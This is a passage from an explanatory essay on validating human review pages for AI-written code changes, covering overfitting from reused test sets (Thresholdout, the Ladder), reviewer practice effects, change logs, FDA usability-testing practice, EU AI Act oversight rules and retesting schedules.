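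The scores become even less reliable when designers use earlier results to decide what to try next. Suppose 40 of the 200 faults involve lost bank replies, and the designers notice that reviewers miss most of them. They add the question "What happens if the bank's reply is lost?" to the page. Detection of these faults rises from 30% to 90%, which raises the test score by 12 points. But if only 2% of faults in real code involve lost replies, the new question raises detection there by only 1.2 points, a tenth of the gain on the test.

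Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, in which each choice of analysis depends on earlier results from the same data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the danger by simulating 10,000 cases for tuning and another 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An imaginary analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets, combined 500 of them into a classifier and tested it on the same held-out cases. The classifier appeared to be right more than 63% of the time, although no classifier could do better than 50% on new cases.

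The analyst mistakenly used the held-out cases both to choose the attributes and to grade the result. A design team makes the same mistake if it tries small edits on its test cases, keeps the edits that seem to help, and then uses the same cases to test the page that combines them.

### Revealing less of each result

One remedy is to let the team use the test many times but tell it less each time. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, needs a tuning set that the team can study freely and a held-out set that it never sees. For a review page, it would work like this:

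1. Reviewers judge both sets with the new version, and the team sees the detection rate for the tuning set.
2. A program compares that rate with the rate for the held-out set.
3. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 4 points, the program just repeats the tuning figure. It varies the threshold slightly at random to make the held-out figure harder to work out.
4. If they differ by more, the program reports the held-out figure with some random noise added, and takes one off a fixed budget.
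5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

If detection is 68% on the tuning set and 66% on the held-out set, the team is told 68% and learns only that its own figure is about right. If held-out detection is 58%, the team is told a figure close to that, such as 59%, and uses up part of its budget. In the noise experiment, this method stopped the useless classifier from looking good. When 20 of the attributes carried information, the analyst could still build a good classifier.

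*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for machine learning competitions, in which contestants submit predictions repeatedly and watch their scores on a leaderboard. The method, also called the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to the nearest multiple of that margin. Suppose the current page has a detection rate of 60% and the margin is 10 points. Versions that score 63%, 57% and 66% all get the answer "60%", and a version that scores 73% gets "70%".

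If 20 equally good versions are tested on 200 faulty changes, the chance that at least one exceeds a 10-point margin by luck is about 4%. With a 5-point margin, the chance is about 79%. But with the wider margin, the team would usually not hear about a real improvement of 8 points.

Blum and Hardt show that the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies it by 10. The same increase multiplies their upper bound on the Ladder's error by only about 1.4. These are worst cases, and contestants in the real competition they examined had hardly overfitted the ordinary leaderboard. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the Ladder needs more test cases in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds. Design teams that share one test should therefore keep a combined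 count of how often they check results on it.

Human reviews are too expensive to collect in the numbers the formal guarantees require. The formula in Dwork and colleagues' proof requires about 1.1 million held-out cases to answer 20 questions to within 10 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one. They don't intend those settings for direct use, but even their experiment used far more cases than most teams could review.

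A pass-or-fail answer is more practical. If the team hears only "fail" until a version passes, and then retires the test, it learns so little that it can divide the acceptable risk of a false pass equally among its attempts. With ten attempts and a total risk of 5%, each attempt gets 0.5%. The test then needs about 650 faulty changes per page, instead of 385, to show a rise in detection from 50% to 60%.

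### Reviewers are part of the test

In a machine learning competition, the test set consists only of cases. A review page's score also depends on the people who use it, so reusing the same reviewers can spoil the test even if they see new code each time.

Reviewers who have tested nine versions know the layout and expect errors. If practice raises detection by 2 points per version, the tenth version will seem 18 points better than the first even if the two are identical. Retesting the old version alongside the new one would correct for this.

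It wouldn't correct for what the designers learn about the reviewers. The designers might notice that these 12 people never scroll past the test results, or that they know a lot about payments but little about password security, and build a page that suits them. Having the reviewers judge more code changes doesn't solve this. If a page's effect on detection varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average effect for 12 reviewers has a standard error of 4.3 points, however many changes each of them judges.

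Complete newcomers aren't representative either, because regular users will have had months to get used to the tool and perhaps to stop checking its work. The best participants have never seen the test or the earlier versions, but have had realistic practice with the current page.

### Four rules and a log

These problems suggest four rules:

| Rule | In practice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh cases | Retire the final test once it has decided something, and move its cases to the tuning set | Engineers must find or create hundreds of new faults |
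| Fresh reviewers | Recruit people who haven't seen earlier versions | A test with 1,540 reviews needs about 39 people if each does 40 |
| Few looks | Set the number in advance for all design teams together | Designers wait longer, and some good versions never get a test |
| A fixed plan | Write down the version, cases, pass mark and weights for each kind of mistake before the test | The team can't correct a poor choice halfway through |

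The team should also log every version it tries, including the ones it drops. A 6-point lead is much weaker evidence when it comes from the best of 20 versions than from the only version tried, and nobody can tell these cases apart if the log leaves out the dropped versions. Each entry should give the exact change, the reason for it, the cases and reviewers used, the results, who saw them and what the team decided.

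For the payment page, one entry might read: "Removed 'Not tested for payments where the bank's reply goes missing.' Reason: shorter page. Rejections fell from 30% to 22%. Kept." If customers complain about double charges four months later, an engineer can search the log for "bank's reply" and find the edit. The team can also spot patterns in the log without running a test. For example, someone should investigate if eight of the last ten edits the team kept had removed or softened a warning.

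### Formative and summative tests

Makers of medical devices already separate tests that guide a design from tests that judge it. According to the Johner Institute, which advises device makers, the international standard for this work, IEC 62366-1, defines formative evaluation as a search for an interface's strengths, weaknesses and unexpected use errors. Summative evaluation comes at the end of development and must provide objective evidence that people can use the interface safely.

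The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes the same distinction in *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), but calls the summative test "human factors validation". According to the consultancy Research Collective, the August 2026 revision changed definitions and documentation but kept the central framework.

Under the FDA's 2016 text, designers running formative tests can use rough prototypes, ask participants to think aloud, and recruit the company's own employees. Validation requires the final design, realistic conditions and participants who represent the actual users. Employees can take part only in rare cases, and participants can't think aloud, because people don't do that in normal use. The company must define success for each task beforehand.

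A company that skips formative work and then finds design flaws in validation has to treat the validation as a formative test. It can't promise to fix the flaws with better instructions or extra training unless it provides new data showing that this works. An AI company could adopt the same rule. If a review page fails its final test, the company shouldn't count it as a pass because it has told reviewers to "be more careful".

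The FDA's recommended sample size, at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users, is less suitable for AI oversight. It is useful for finding design flaws, since a flaw that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of showing up at least once among 15 people. But if 15 people each judge one faulty change and the true detection rate is 60%, the standard error is almost 13 points, so a team that needs to compare detection rates must test far more cases.

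### Who runs the final test, and when to repeat it

The people who designed the page shouldn't choose the final cases or see them before the test. A separate group in the same company could run the test if it can block a release and doesn't earn a bonus for meeting release dates. Outside testers would be more independent, but they cost more and know less about the code. The FDA encourages device makers to submit a draft test plan before they start testing, and an AI company could give its plan to a customer or auditor.

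Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions, is another useful precedent. It uses one part of the hidden cases for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. Contestants see the final ranking only after the competition ends.

An oversight tool needs a new final test when the explanation generator, the kind of work or the group of reviewers changes substantially. It also needs one when the AI model is replaced, even if the page looks the same, because the new model's errors may be subtler and reviewers would then catch a smaller share of them.

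The FDA's paperwork rules would be a poor guide here. In a July 2026 presentation of *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026), officials discussed software that detects lesions in the gut. If the maker improves the detection algorithm without changing the interface, it needs to submit only a short summary of its human factors work. But replacing an infusion pump's monochrome screen with a touchscreen calls for a full report with a new validation study. The officials stressed that these categories determine what a company submits, not what testing it should do.

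If another company supplies the model, its updates may change the model's behaviour without the toolmaker planning any change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists monitoring for unusual outputs among the possible safeguards. A small known-error test at regular intervals would also check whether reviewers still catch the model's mistakes.

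### Signals for everyday revisions

Between final tests, the team can try versions on the tuning set as often as it likes, because it won't use those scores to judge the finished page. It can also repair broken links and make test results load faster without asking whether this raises acceptance.

Mistaken rejections are more informative than rejections in general. If a second engineer finds that a rejected change was sound, the designers can ask the reviewer what went wrong. However, it isn't safe to keep whichever page has the fewest mistaken rejections. Version A in the earlier example halved them, but reviewers accepted more errors with it. The team should use mistaken rejections to judge a page only if it also measures how well reviewers detect known errors.

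The time people need to find a known error is another useful signal, if the team also counts people who never find it. Suppose six of ten reviewers find a fault with the old page, after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 minutes. With the new page, only the three fastest find it, after 2, 4 and 6 minutes. The average time falls from 7 minutes to 4, although the new page is clearly worse. The share of reviewers who find the fault within ten minutes falls from 50% to 30%, which correctly reflects the decline.

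The team can still use the disagreement rate to decide where to look, but not which version to keep. If reviewers suddenly reject far more payment changes, someone should read those rejections.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. But it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch, and a person can be well aware of the bias and still miss most errors.

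Other parts of the Act come closer. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and Annex IV requires their technical documentation to include an assessment of the oversight measures. A provider could choose the detection rate as one of its metrics, but neither provision requires this.

Punzi and colleagues' toolkit for hiring software shows how a company might document compliance. It turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 488 questions. The sample question for Article 14 is what information and tools help recruiters interpret a candidate's score, and the suggested evidence is the output of those tools. That output would prove that recruiters get an explanation, but not that the explanation helps them notice a wrong score.

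Technical standards could still add a requirement to measure detection. Authorities presume that a system complies with the Act if it meets the official harmonised standards. The European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that only the quality management standard has been published so far and the others are still in development.

The oversight duty doesn't apply yet either. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and education, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment left the oversight duties for Annex III systems unchanged. A tool for reviewing an online shop's code probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so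 its makers would need their own reasons to test it.

### Weekly releases

Many software companies release a new version every week, and a full test for each release would be far too slow. A team that handles 200 reviews a day does about 50,000 in a working year. Weekly tests of 1,540 reviews each would add about 80,000. Four tests a year would add about 6,200, or 12%, which is a lot of extra work but possible for a tool that guards payments.

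With quarterly tests, though, weekly revisions could lower detection by 17 points between tests, at the rate in the earlier example of a revision loop. It would be safer to test after a set number of revisions, such as every ten, than by the calendar. If detection had dropped, the team could go back to the last version of the page that passed. The company can also keep releasing other software every week without changing the review page's wording.

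*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) presents statistical methods for approving a series of updates to medical algorithms with the same test data. The methods are suitable for small samples. With them, the team would need fewer test cases but would still need fresh reviewers.

Some edits need only a small test. The FDA lets device makers limit a retest to the aspects of use that a modification affects. Suppose cutting the caveat about lost bank replies would lower detection of lost-reply faults from 70% to 30%. The team could notice a fall that large with about 21 such faults per page. If these faults are 3% of all faults, overall detection would drop by only 1.2 points, and the team would need about 26,000 faulty changes per page to notice the drop in a general test.

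A targeted test works here because the caveat describes the fault that reviewers might miss without it. A more confident tone could affect how well reviewers catch any kind of fault, so a change like that should wait for the next full test.
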